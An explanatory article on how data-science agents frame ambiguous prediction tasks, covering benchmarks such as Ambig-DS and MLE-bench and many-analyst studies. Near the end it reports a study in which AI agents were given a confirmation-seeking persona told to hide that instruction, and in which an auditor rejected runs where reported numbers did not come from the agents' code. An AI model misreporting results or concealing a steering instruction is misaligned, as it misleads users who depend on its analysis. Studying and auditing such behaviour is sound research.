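# Ambiguous task framing in data-science agents and how benchmarks can test for it

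## What a data-science agent decides before it builds a model

A data-science agent is a language model that writes and runs code to analyze a dataset or build a predictive model from it. A user gives it a request in ordinary language and one or more data files. The agent opens the files, cleans the data, tries models, fixes code that fails and returns a result, which may be a number, a written answer, a chart or a file of predictions. *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes them as extracting insight from raw data "with minimal human intervention".

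Before an agent can build a model, someone has to turn the request into a definite task. The choices this requires are called the task's framing, and the two most important are what to predict or estimate and how to measure success. Often the user has already made them. If not, the agent has to. The framing is ambiguous when the request and the data leave the agent more than one reasonable choice.

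### One request, two lists of lost customers

A manager at a company that sells monthly subscriptions might give the agent the customer records and ask for "the customers we are about to lose".

This looks like a job for supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. The features are the facts the company holds about each customer, such as price plan, months subscribed and number of support complaints. The target is the outcome the model learns to predict. The training data consists of past customers whose outcomes the agent can see. The agent then applies the trained model to the test data, a separate group of customers whose outcomes it cannot see, and writes one prediction per customer to a file, called the submission file in contests and benchmarks. A program scores the file against the hidden outcomes using a fixed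 formula, the metric.

The company's records have no column headed "lost", so the agent must build the target from other columns. Suppose it looks back to 1 March, when the six customers below were all paying, and checks what each of them did next. It could define a lost customer either as one who cancelled within 30 days or as one who did not use the service for 60 days.

| Customer | Cancelled on | Use of the service, 1 March to 30 April | Lost, if lost means cancelled within 30 days | Lost, if lost means inactive for 60 days |
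|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 March | until 11 March | yes | no |
| B | – | none | no | yes |
| C | 5 March | none | yes | yes |
| D | – | every week | no | no |
| E | – | none | no | yes |
| F | 20 April | until 18 April | no | no |

The two definitions give different answers for A, B and E, half of the customers in the table. Neither includes customer F, who left seven weeks after the starting date. Which list is more useful depends on the manager's plans. A manager forecasting revenue would want the list of cancellations, because B and E are still paying. If the goal is to win people back, the manager might prefer the list of inactive customers, since a customer who has already cancelled is harder to reach.

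Research on churn, the loss of customers, has the same split. *A Survey on Churn Analysis* (2020) separates contractual churn, where the customer formally cancels, from non-contractual churn, where the analyst infers the loss from a long enough period of inactivity. Researchers don't agree on how long that period should be. In retail, according to *ChurnNet* (2026), some studies use a fixed window of 3, 6 or 12 months without a purchase, while others set the window by each customer's usual gap between purchases. *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (2018) explains that in online games, a short window wrongly counts people who play only at weekends as gone, while a long one identifies leavers too late to persuade them to return. Earlier studies of games had used ten days or two weeks, but the competition's organisers chose a window closer to four weeks.

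### Why the metric changes what the agent should hand in

Suppose the manager defines a lost customer as one who cancels within 30 days. The agent still has to decide whether to fill the file with hard labels, 1 for lost and 0 for staying, or with each customer's probability of being lost, such as 0.3. The right choice depends on the metric.

Accuracy is the share of hard labels that are correct. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the predictions rank the customers. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one lost and one staying customer in which the lost customer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

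Now let two models, X and Y, assign probabilities to the six customers, as if these were the test data.

| Customer | Cancelled within 30 days | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| D | no | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| E | no | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| F | no | 0.15 | 0.25 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.5, model X labels nobody as lost and gets four of six customers right, an accuracy of 67%. Model Y flags A but misses C and gets five right, or 83%. An agent that selects models by accuracy at that cut-off would keep Y, while one that selects by ROC-AUC would keep X. ROC-AUC is the share of pairs of one lost and one staying customer in which the model ranks the lost customer higher. Two lost and four staying customers form eight pairs, and model X ranks the lost customer higher in all eight, for a score of 1. Model Y ranks A above all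 four staying customers and C below all four, so it gets four of the eight pairs right and scores 0.5.

The form of the predictions matters just as much. If the agent converts model X's probabilities to hard labels and the scoring program computes ROC-AUC, every customer gets a score of 0, so every pair is a tie and the result drops from 1 to 0.5. If the metric is accuracy, the agent needs hard labels, but it should first look for a better cut-off. At 0.25, model X classifies all six customers correctly. In practice, the agent would tune the cut-off on part of the training data, since it cannot see the test outcomes. Because each metric calls for its own form of output, it makes sense to treat the metric and the form of output as a single choice, the objective.

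Accuracy can also be misleading when the outcome is rare. If 5 customers in 100 cancel, a file that labels everyone as staying scores 95% but doesn't give the manager the name of any customer who will cancel.

The choice of target can negate all of this work. Model X's predictions scored perfectly for cancellation, but under the inactivity definition, where B, C and E are the lost customers, they rank only five of nine pairs correctly. That gives an ROC-AUC of 0.56, little better than guessing.

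### From a business goal to a prediction problem

Before choosing a target, the agent has to decide what type of question the manager is asking. The biostatisticians Leek and Peng (2015) argued in *What Is the Question?*, an article in *Science*, that mistaking the type of question is the most common failure in data analysis. They distinguish six types, listed below with examples from the subscription company in the right-hand column.

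| Type | What the analysis does | The company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | summarises the data at hand | How many customers cancelled last quarter? |
| Exploratory | searches for patterns that suggest ideas | Does anything in the records go along with cancelling? |
| Inferential | estimates whether a pattern holds beyond the dataset | Do customers who complain cancel more often in general? |
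| Predictive | uses some measurements to predict another for one person or unit | Which customers will cancel in the next 30 days? |
| Causal | finds what happens on average to one measurement when another changes | How far would a discount lower the cancellation rate? |
| Mechanistic | shows that one change always produces a specific effect | no realistic version |

The manager's wording suggests a predictive question. But if the plan is to send a discount to everyone on the list, the manager needs to know who would stay because of the discount, which is a causal question. The customers most likely to leave may include many whom no discount would keep. Leek and Peng warn that a predictive analysis shows only that one measurement can be predicted from others, not necessarily why. Their claim about the most frequent failure is an expert judgement, not a count. They base it on their own experience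 and some well-known cases, such as studies of an association between mobile phones and brain cancer that people read as proof of cause. Sorting the questions is useful even if some other error is more common.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe in detail how people turn a goal into a target. One of the two spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews during that time. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp worried that dealers would stop buying, and its project manager asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads.

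Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead for a dealer was one that dealer would finance. To predict that, the team needed records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them. The team turned instead to credit scores, which CarCorp held for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Market analysis indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team tried to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the cutoff. The models did at best slightly better than a coin toss in that range, and the company halted the project.

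Everyone kept describing the goal as better leads, even though what the model had to predict had changed from a dealer's decision to a credit score. Under the earlier version, CarCorp could still send a person with a score of 480 to the dealer most likely to lend, whereas under the later one it might not send that person to any dealer. Passi and Barocas do not call either version fairer, because matching people to dealers by past decisions would also reproduce any biases in those decisions. They found that the available data and the cost of buying more shaped the choice far more than any debate about values. This is one project at one company, which they picked because problem formulation was especially visible in it, though they report similar dynamics in other projects there.

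An agent has other choices to make besides the target and metric. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists three decisions in formulating a prediction problem: the target, the inputs and the "prediction universe", meaning the set of cases the model covers. The subscription company, for instance, would have to specify whether people on a free trial count as customers.

CarCorp's data scientists could consult the business staff again whenever a definition proved unworkable, but an agent that works alone has only the request and the files.

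### How benchmarks settle the framing in advance

Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Two benchmarks, DSBench and MLE-bench, take prediction tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. In these tasks, the contest organisers have already chosen the target and the metric.

*DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains 74 modelling tasks, alongside 466 questions from a financial-modelling contest. For each modelling task, the agent receives a description, a training set, a test set and a sample submission file, and returns its own submission file. The original test outcomes are not public, so *DSBench* splits each original training set 8 to 2 and keeps the smaller part for scoring.

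One task is to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The data fields include three counts that a reader could take for demand: rentals by casual users, rentals by registered users and the total. The description specifies the hourly total as the target and root mean squared logarithmic error as the metric. This metric penalises errors roughly by their size relative to the true value, so predicting 20 rentals instead of 10 is penalised about as much as predicting 200 instead of 100. The sample file also shows the target's column heading, "count", so an agent that skimmed the description could still identify the target.

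The 74 tasks use 18 different metrics, and to average over them Jing and colleagues convert each result to a common scale:

relative performance gap = average over tasks of max((p − b) / (g − b), 0)

Here p is the agent's result on the contest's own metric, b is a baseline, and g is the best known result. With a baseline accuracy of 0.60 and a best result of 0.90, an agent that reaches 0.75 scores 0.5 on the task.

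*MLE-bench*, which OpenAI released a month later, has stricter entry rules. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 completed Kaggle contests, excluded those run by community members, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. At least two machine-learning engineers checked each of the 75. One criterion was that the description contain no major ambiguity that could be resolved only through the discussion forum or other outside material. According to its instructions, the agent is graded on the metric in the contest description. While working, it can call a tool that checks whether its file is in a valid format but gives no score. The agent can earn a bronze, silver or gold medal, depending on how its result compares with the human contestants' leaderboard.

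The target and metric must be fixed beforehand so that a program can score the file and people can compare the agent with human contestants. The agent still has hard work to do, from choosing features to finding out why a model trains badly. At launch, the best combination of model and software won a medal in 16.9% of the MLE-bench contests. That figure, like any newer one on the same tasks, measures how well an agent builds a model for a stated purpose.

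Such a score cannot show whether the agent would notice that the purpose was missing. An agent that would ask about an unclear target and one that would take the first plausible column can earn the same score on the bicycle task, because the instructions specify that they must predict the total. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that in real AI research, "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem".

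Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of work but still define the task for the agent. The example task in *AgenticDataBench* specifies both the target, late repayment of loans, and the metric, AUC. *DSAgentBench* (2026) covers more of a data scientist's workflow, including the search for data, but its task logic, expected outputs and scoring programs were also defined in advance by human experts. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tests the skill these benchmarks leave out. It uses tasks from DSBench and MLE-bench, with the information that determines the target or the metric removed.

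## When an analytic request counts as ambiguous

Stoisser and colleagues define an ambiguous task by the number of reasonable ways to frame it. The agent receives an observation o = (p, d), made up of a prompt p and data d, and commits to a framing θ = (T, M), made up of a target T and an objective M. C(o) is the set of admissible framings, those that are reasonable given both the prompt and the data. The task is fully specified if C(o) has exactly one member and ambiguous if it has more than one.

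The original bicycle task has one admissible framing, with total hourly rentals as the target. In the ambiguous version, the training file has two columns named val_1 and val_2, and the prompt only asks the agent to "predict value". One column contains the real rental counts and the other contains figures the researchers generated. C(o) now has at least two members, which differ in T. In another task, the agent predicts whether an aerial photograph shows a cactus. The original prompt names ROC-AUC as the metric, while the ambiguous one mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". Here the framings differ in M, so the agent doesn't know whether to submit probabilities or hard labels.

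Because the observation includes the data, the same request can be clear with one dataset and ambiguous with another. Suppose the subscription company's records had a column headed "cancelled within 30 days" and no information about use of the service. The manager's request for "the customers we are about to lose" would have one obvious target. The definition covers only two of the choices in a framing. Stoisser and colleagues hold fixed the others, such as which features will be available at prediction time, so a task that is clear by their definition may still leave those choices open.

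### Who decides which framings are admissible

Everything in this definition depends on the word "admissible", and Stoisser and colleagues tie it to a checking procedure. A language model and then a human reviewer examine each edited task and keep it only if it meets four conditions:

1. The task admits at least two reasonable framings.
2. Those framings remain plausible after the reviewer has considered both the prompt and the data.
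3. Settling the question would change a choice that a competent solver should make.
4. The edit removed only the information needed to create the ambiguity.

This definition is circular. A task is ambiguous if the procedure finds that it admits more than one framing, and the procedure's first condition is that the task admits at least two reasonable framings. The definition does not explain what ambiguity is, because it leaves "reasonable" undefined. The procedure could still measure ambiguity, but only if reviewers reached the same verdicts on the same tasks and those verdicts predicted something the reviewers had not already assumed.

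The evidence on agreement is moderate. Three language models applied the checklist separately, and their decisions to keep or reject a task matched the final human-reviewed decision in 80% to 85% of cases. These figures are not corrected for chance. Stoisser and colleagues kept 112 of the 149 tasks they screened, or 75%. If the audit covered a similar mix, a model that approved every task would have matched about 75% of the decisions.

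A separate test of the target tasks is more convincing. If both columns are equally admissible, no method should pick the intended one much more than half the time. Stoisser and colleagues tried six methods, including statistical comparisons of the columns and language models reasoning about the subject matter. The methods picked the intended column in 49% to 63% of the 51 tasks, and every 95% confidence interval included 50%. The best result, 62.7%, had an interval from 49.0% to 74.7%, so some prompts may still contain a weak clue. But the test doesn't rely on anyone's sense of what is reasonable, so it gives the definition some support that isn't circular.

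The test offers a choice between two columns, but an agent may come up with a third option. On the bicycle task, the model Gemini 3 Flash assumed that val_1 and val_2 were rentals by casual and registered users, so it added them and predicted the sum. Stoisser and colleagues describe this reading as plausible but unsupported by the prompt and data. Whether it belongs in C(o) depends on how much background knowledge the reviewer lets the agent use.

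A reviewer can show that a task is ambiguous by finding two admissible framings, so overlooking another does little harm. Showing that a task is clear is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every alternative. Stoisser and colleagues treat the original contest tasks as clear, but when they let agents ask about them, a language model classified a few of the agents' questions as pointing to a real gap. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened on 6% of the target tasks, or about three of the 51.

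### Differences that change the work

The third condition on the checklist, decision relevance, excludes vagueness that makes no practical difference. The manager never said how soon "about to lose" means. With the six customers in the earlier example, limits of 30 and 45 days after 1 March both select A and C, so the training data would be identical and the agent wouldn't need to know which limit the manager meant. A 60-day limit would add F, who cancelled on 20 April, so the choice between 60 days and a shorter limit would matter.

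Metrics work the same way. Mean squared error and its square root always rank two models in the same order on the same test data, so an agent that doesn't know which one applies can carry on. Mean absolute error can rank them differently. Suppose five customers spend 10, 10, 20, 30 and 130 euros, and the agent must predict one figure for all of them. The median, 20, gives the lowest mean absolute error, 28 euros, while the mean, 40, gives 36. But the mean has the lower root mean squared error, about 46 euros against 50 for the median.

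The instructions to the checking model describe decision relevance as true "essentially by construction" for targets, since a different column means a different model. This condition therefore filters out very few target tasks. It matters more for metrics, where Stoisser and colleagues rejected some candidates because the alternative metrics would not have changed the solver's decisions. It may also be the hardest condition to judge, since the lowest agreement in their audit was GPT-5.4's 71% on decision relevance.

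Another option is to test for ambiguity by running agents on the task. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, sorts its variants by the results of agent trials. A variant is "outcome-critical" if agents consistently fail without the missing information, while others are "divergent" or "benign", depending on the outcomes the agents reach. This method relies less on reviewers' opinions, but the classification depends on which agents are tested. If every agent in the trial submits probabilities by default, a missing metric could look harmless on a task scored by ROC-AUC.

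### When users leave choices open on purpose

Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, argue that leaving a choice open in a request is often a sensible way to divide the work between the user and the system, rather than a fault. They study questions people ask systems that search and analyze tables. To answer a question, such a system needs what they call an actionable interpretation, a specific analytical procedure applied to an exact set of data.

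Gomm and colleagues distinguish three types of grounding, or ways to supply the missing details. In user-provided grounding, the user states a detail or makes it clear from context, as with "past 20 years" when the current year is known. Conventional grounding relies on common knowledge, so "highest mountain" means the highest in the world. In selective grounding, the user leaves the system to choose from a well-defined set of reasonable options.

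A query is cooperative if these sources yield at least one valid interpretation, and uncooperative otherwise. A cooperative query is unambiguous if it has a single interpretation and requires no selective grounding. The first row of the table shows a fully spelled-out request as a comparison, and the remaining rows apply this framework to Gomm and colleagues' examples.

| Request | What remains open | Type of query |
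|---|---|---|
| Mean of the daily temperatures in Copenhagen, June to August 2024 | nothing of consequence | unambiguous |
| Highest mountain | the region, which convention settles | unambiguous |
| Average summer temperature in Copenhagen | the years, the dates of summer, mean or median | cooperative, ambiguous |
| Relationship between two variables | the measure of association | cooperative, ambiguous |
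| Average temperature | the place, with no basis for choosing one | uncooperative |

The set definition would separate the last three rows less clearly. Thousands of places could complete the request for an average temperature. If each counts as reasonable, C(o) is very large, and if none does, it is empty. Gomm and colleagues look at whether the system has good grounds for choosing, which can't be determined from the number of options.

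Their case for treating open choices as delegation has four steps:

1. People who cooperate in conversation give as much information as they think the other side needs, and no more. The philosopher Paul Grice called this the maxim of quantity.
2. People do the same when they question a data system, so they omit what they expect it to work out.
3. When the remaining options are well defined and reasonable, leaving them open is a deliberate way to let the system choose.
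4. A system that picks one of those options has therefore done what the user wanted.

Gomm and colleagues conclude that "underspecification is a feature, not a problem". They cite earlier research for the first two steps of their argument, including a study of Grice's principles in conversations between people and AI systems. Their claim that users leave choices open deliberately has less support, because they classify the wording of queries and do not ask the people who wrote them what they meant. They also cite the information scientist Nicholas Belkin, who argued that people cannot specify exactly what they need because the need arises from gaps in their knowledge. For example, a manager who has never heard of rank correlation can't have deliberately left the choice of correlation measure to the system.

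A weaker claim would avoid this difficulty. The manager need not have considered the options, as long as he or she would accept any of them after an explanation. The system could then choose freely. But the user has to be indifferent about each particular choice, and the wording of a request may not show whether that is so.

### Handing over the method but not the goal

One reply to Gomm and colleagues is that a user can delegate the method without delegating the goal. The manager probably doesn't care whether the agent uses a decision tree or a neural network, as long as the predictions are good. But the agent can't choose the definition of a lost customer as freely, because the right list depends on the manager's plans. The two columns in the bicycle task also form a well-defined set of options, but only one contains the rentals the user wants to predict.

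Gomm and colleagues' position is milder than their slogan. They would let a system choose only among reasonable options, want it to disclose its choices so that users can correct them, and recommend dialogue where an ambiguity cannot be resolved. Stoisser and colleagues, by contrast, want the agent to ask whenever a task is ambiguous. An agent could use the distinction between method and goal to decide which approach fits, but the distinction is hard to draw because some ordinary statistical choices involve both.

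A request for an "average" can be ambiguous because the word can refer to the mean or the median. When American baseball players went on strike in 1994 over the owners' plan to cap salaries, the two sides disagreed about what players earned on average. According to an article in the statistics magazine Significance, the players used the median and the owners used the mean because they were trying to answer different questions. The median is the salary of the player in the middle, while the mean multiplied by the number of players gives the total wage bill, which matters to someone who has to pay it. A few very large salaries can make the mean much higher than the median. Summer temperatures in Copenhagen have no such extremes, so the mean and median should be close, and a user would rarely care which one the system reported. The system can therefore safely choose between them for the temperatures,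 but not for the salaries.

Gomm and colleagues' example of a "relationship between" two variables is no easier to interpret. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the data follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures how consistently one variable rises with the other. Suppose five customers made 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 complaints and then went 1, 2, 4, 8 and 100 days without using the service. Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the two orders match perfectly, while Pearson's is about 0.75. Both coefficients give the same answer to a manager who only wants to know whether complaints and inactivity go together, but a manager who plans to estimate inactivity from complaints with a straight line needs to know that the line fits poorly.

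*Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, by the statistician David Hand (1994), describes translating a client's question into a statistical one as a shared responsibility and among the hardest parts of an analysis. In a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Hand compares Spearman's coefficient with Kendall's, which uses only the order of the values, and concludes that the right choice "depends on what you want to know". On that view, even choosing between two rank correlations can mean choosing between two questions. Gomm and colleagues treat the phrase "relationship between" inconsistently. Their main text presents it as delegating the choice of method, but their instructions to the language model that sorted queries from 15 datasets list it, alongside "tell me about", as an example of vague intent.

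Sometimes the user leaves the choice of goal to the agent. A manager who gives an agent customer records and asks it to look for anything interesting has no particular target in mind and is inviting the agent to choose the question.

Passi and Barocas found no settled goal at CarCorp, the company that sold leads to car dealers, whereas both sides of the argument assume that the user has a goal and either keeps or delegates it. Each new definition of a good lead changed how CarCorp's staff understood the project. After the project failed, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling different kinds of low credit score apart and did not mention the earlier difficulty of defining a good lead. If an agent had asked CarCorp for the intended target at the start, the company might have given an answer that it would abandon within weeks.

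Under the set definition, a request can be ambiguous even if nobody has chosen a framing, because it may still admit several. But scoring an agent's choice as wrong requires an intended framing. Stoisser and colleagues take theirs from the original contests and acknowledge that this framing is a scoring convention, not the only correct reading of the ambiguous task.

### Problems that resemble ambiguity

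Researchers disagree about whether ambiguity is a form of underspecification. *LHAW* uses "ambiguity" for requests with several valid interpretations, each of which could lead to a complete answer, and "underspecification" for requests that an agent cannot fulfil without more information. *AM-Bench* (2026), which also tests agents on incomplete requests, treats ambiguous and missing information as two forms of underspecification. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, likewise calls a question "underspecified" if it lacks a component or contains a word or name with several possible meanings.

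For a data-science agent, the practical difference is whether the work can continue. If the manager forgets to attach the customer file, the agent has nothing to analyze, so the problem is hard to miss. But if the metric is missing, the agent can still train a model, choose an output format and submit a valid file. Under AM-Bench's definitions, the deleted metric is missing information because the prompt omits a key requirement. Under the set definition, the task is ambiguous because several metrics remain reasonable.

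A request can also rest on a false premise. Suppose the manager asks why cancellations doubled in March, when they fell. The question has one clear meaning, so the agent needs to correct the manager rather than choose between interpretations. *MultiHoax* (2025), a dataset of such questions, describes the task as identifying and rejecting the flawed premise. A request can also be ambiguous and have a false premise at the same time. If the manager asks for predictions of the "churn" column and the file has no such column, the agent has to point out the mistake, and it still doesn't know which target the manager wants.

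In machine learning, "underspecification" has another meaning, which concerns the trained model rather than the request. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on data held out for testing. Those models may behave differently in deployment.

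In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained fifty image-recognition models on the same data with the same design. They changed only the random seed, which sets the model's starting point and the order of the training data. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but on images with added blur, pixelation or other damage, some of the scores varied by orders of magnitude more. Models for detecting eye disease also differed more than their ordinary test results would suggest when the images came from a new type of camera.

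The target and the metric stayed the same throughout these experiments. D'Amour and Heller list prediction problems that don't match the intended use as a separate, already familiar cause of failure, and Stoisser and colleagues note that they use "underspecification" in a different sense. The two senses overlap in that D'Amour and Heller describe a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those that training enforces, and an unstated target leaves a similar gap. But a user can settle the target by answering a question. If the team were told that the eye-disease model must work with a new camera, they would still have to test several equally accurate models on images from that camera to find out which ones do.

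## Different goals and different methods: why analysts of the same data disagree

Suppose the manager of the subscription company gives two analysts the same question and the same customer records, and they return opposite answers. They may have estimated different quantities, or they may have estimated the same quantity but cleaned the data or built the statistical model differently. The manager can settle a disagreement about quantities by explaining which one matters, but may have no opinion on how to treat missing records.

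Statisticians call the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate its estimand.

### One question with two correct answers

The manager asks, "Do customers with a discount cancel more often?" The company has given its discount mostly to new customers, and its records show the following.

| Customers | Cancelled, with discount | Cancelled, without discount |
|---|---|---|
| New | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
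| Long-standing | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

One analyst compares all customers and reports that the cancellation rate is 9 percentage points higher among those with a discount. The other makes the same comparison separately for new and long-standing customers, and reports that the rate is 10 points lower with a discount in the first group and 5 points lower in the second. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because new customers cancel more often and received four-fifths of the discounts.

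Both analysts are right. A manager forecasting how many discounted customers will leave needs the overall figure of 25%. If the manager wants to know whether the discount keeps customers from leaving, the comparison within groups is more useful, but it shows the discount's effect only if the customers with and without the discount in each group are otherwise alike.

Even the second analyst could report more than one quantity. The reduction averages 7.5 points over all 2,000 customers, half of whom are new. It is 9 points among the 1,000 who already have the discount, which is the relevant figure for a manager thinking of ending the offer. It would be 6 points among those without the discount, which matters if the manager is thinking of extending the offer.

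The choice of scale also affects which customers the discount appears to help more. The odds of cancelling are the probability of cancelling divided by the probability of staying, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. The discount's odds ratio is 0.64 among new customers and 0.47 among long-standing ones, where 1 would mean no difference. The discount therefore appears to work better for new customers when measured in percentage points, but for long-standing customers when measured by the odds ratio.

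The sociologists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart argued in 2021 that researchers should choose a statistical model only after stating their estimand, which specifies a quantity for each person and the population over which to average it. For a manager thinking of ending the discount, the estimand would be the discount's effect on a customer's chance of cancelling, averaged over the customers who have it now. Two analysts who agree on this estimand could still get different results. One might count customers as new for six months and the other for a year, or one might drop customers with no recorded start date while the other estimates the missing dates.

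### What human teams disagreed about

In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In a well-known 2018 example led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,034 players and 3,147 referees. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from about 0.9 to 2.9. The median was 1.31, so the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin.

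Silberzahn's group tried to explain the spread by the type of statistical model and the number of control variables, with little success. In 2021, two sociologists at LMU Munich read the teams' reports and proposed another explanation, that the teams had interpreted the question in at least four ways. Some teams compared the overall rates of red cards, as the literal wording suggests. Most looked for discrimination, meaning that referees treat a dark-skinned player differently from an otherwise similar light-skinned one. Others searched for the set of variables that best explained red cards, to see whether skin tone was among them. Still others tried unorthodox techniques to add something new to the pool of results.

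The overall comparison and the search for discrimination correspond to different regressions:

red card = α + β × skin tone + error

red card = α* + β* × skin tone + controls + error*

Here β is the overall difference, and β* is the difference between players who are alike on the control variables. For cancellations and discounts in the manager's table, the same two equations would give a β of +9 points and, with new or long-standing status as the control, a β* of −7.5 points.

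An analyst can't choose the controls without knowing the question. It makes sense for an analyst looking for discrimination to control for a player's position, since some positions may involve more fouls. But controlling for goals scored would distort the result, because a player who is sent off misses the rest of that match and at least the next one, which leaves less time to score. A team that only wants the best-fitting model might include goals anyway. According to Matt Clancy's *One Study, Many Results*, the teams' choices varied so much that only one variable besides the number of games appeared in more than half of their models.

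The Munich sociologists then estimated hundreds of models for the discrimination question, each with a different combination of defensible choices. This is called a multiverse analysis. The results varied much less than those of the 29 teams, which supports the view that an unclear question caused much of the original disagreement. This evidence is indirect, though. Most of the teams' reports did not state a question clearly enough for the sociologists to sort the teams by interpretation, so they could not measure how much of the spread came from differences in interpretation. The range of the new results also depended on the judgement of two researchers, rather than 29 teams, about which models were sensible.

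In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries and submitted 1,261 models, no two identical. Estimated effects ranged from large and negative to large and positive.

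The teams had to decide what "immigration" and "support" meant in the hypothesis. They could measure immigration as the share of immigrants in the population or the yearly change in their number, and support using any of six survey questions about areas such as pensions and health care. Sixteen teams treated the two measures of immigration as separate hypotheses and submitted different conclusions for them. Breznau and colleagues acknowledge that the central concepts were open to broad interpretation, which they consider typical of research on human societies.

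They coded 166 decisions in the teams' work and tried to explain the results using the 107 that at least three teams had made. More than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. The coded decisions included the choice of immigration measure and survey question, so neither these differences in goal nor the recorded differences in method explain much of the spread. Some teams may have pursued different questions in ways the coding didn't capture, but the study provides no direct evidence of this.

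Organisers of many-analyst studies may also pick questions on which experts are known to disagree, which would exaggerate how often analysts disagree in general. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reduces that risk by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five researchers reanalyzed one claim from each study. Nearly 500 analysts took part, and they often reached different conclusions from the same data, according to the Max Planck Institute's notice *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026).

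### Fixing the estimand for AI analysts

With AI agents, researchers can repeat an analysis thousands of times and control what the analysts are told. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three tasks and held the estimand fixed in each by specifying a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate.

| Data | Hypothesis | Quantity every agent had to estimate |
|---|---|---|
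| Soccer referees, from the 2018 study | Players with dark skin get more red cards | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| A randomised trial of AI help with programming | AI help increases the time a task takes | Ratio of average times with and without AI, comparing tasks within each developer |
| US election surveys | People who watch more television news show a tighter link between ideology and policy positions | Standardised regression coefficient of news viewing as a predictor of mismatch between ideology and policy positions |

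The agents ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. They decided for themselves how to clean the data, handle missing values, choose control variables and build the model. Each had to report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval and a p-value, and state whether the hypothesis was supported.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions, using five personas. The standard persona was a neutral expert statistician. The sceptical persona suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the positive persona was convinced that it was true but still had to follow sound practice. The confirmation-seeking persona had to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis and present the most supportive analysis as the main one. The fifth persona was a more extreme version of this one, which made confirmation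 the agent's primary objective and told it not to mention the instruction in its report.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs. Among other things, it checked whether the agent had estimated the specified quantity and whether the agent's code had produced the reported numbers. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected 23% of the runs with the standard persona and 57% of those with the strongest confirmation-seeking persona. In some rejected runs, the agent had estimated the wrong quantity, so even an explicit instruction did not guarantee that an agent pursued the intended goal.

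Agents still disagreed after the audit, and valid runs on the television task produced both negative and positive effects. Across the three tasks, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one, with the smallest gap on the television task and the largest on the programming trial. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them.

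The 34-to-66-point gap is a poor measure of ordinary disagreement over method, because the confirmation-seeking agents had instructions to look for a particular answer. Their estimand was fixed, but their purpose was not neutral. The sceptical and positive personas, which had different expectations but no instruction to look for support, differed only modestly. The spread among agents with the same neutral instructions is a better guide to what happens when a user asks for an analysis without requesting a particular answer.

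Fixing the estimand removes disagreements such as the one between percentage points and odds ratios in the discount example. It also stops one agent from reporting the overall difference while another reports an average of within-group differences. Agents should then differ only in how they estimate the agreed quantity, including how they calculate its uncertainty.

Fixing the estimand does not completely separate differences in goal from differences in method. The soccer estimand is an "adjusted" difference, but the agents could choose which variables to adjust for. One agent might control for a player's position, and so compare players in similar roles, while another controls only for age and league. If position affects how often players commit fouls, the two agents are estimating different quantities, even though both are called the adjusted difference. Some of the remaining spread may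 therefore come from differences in goal.

In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented analysis of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, including details of its model, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the choices the team had not written down made little difference for that analysis.

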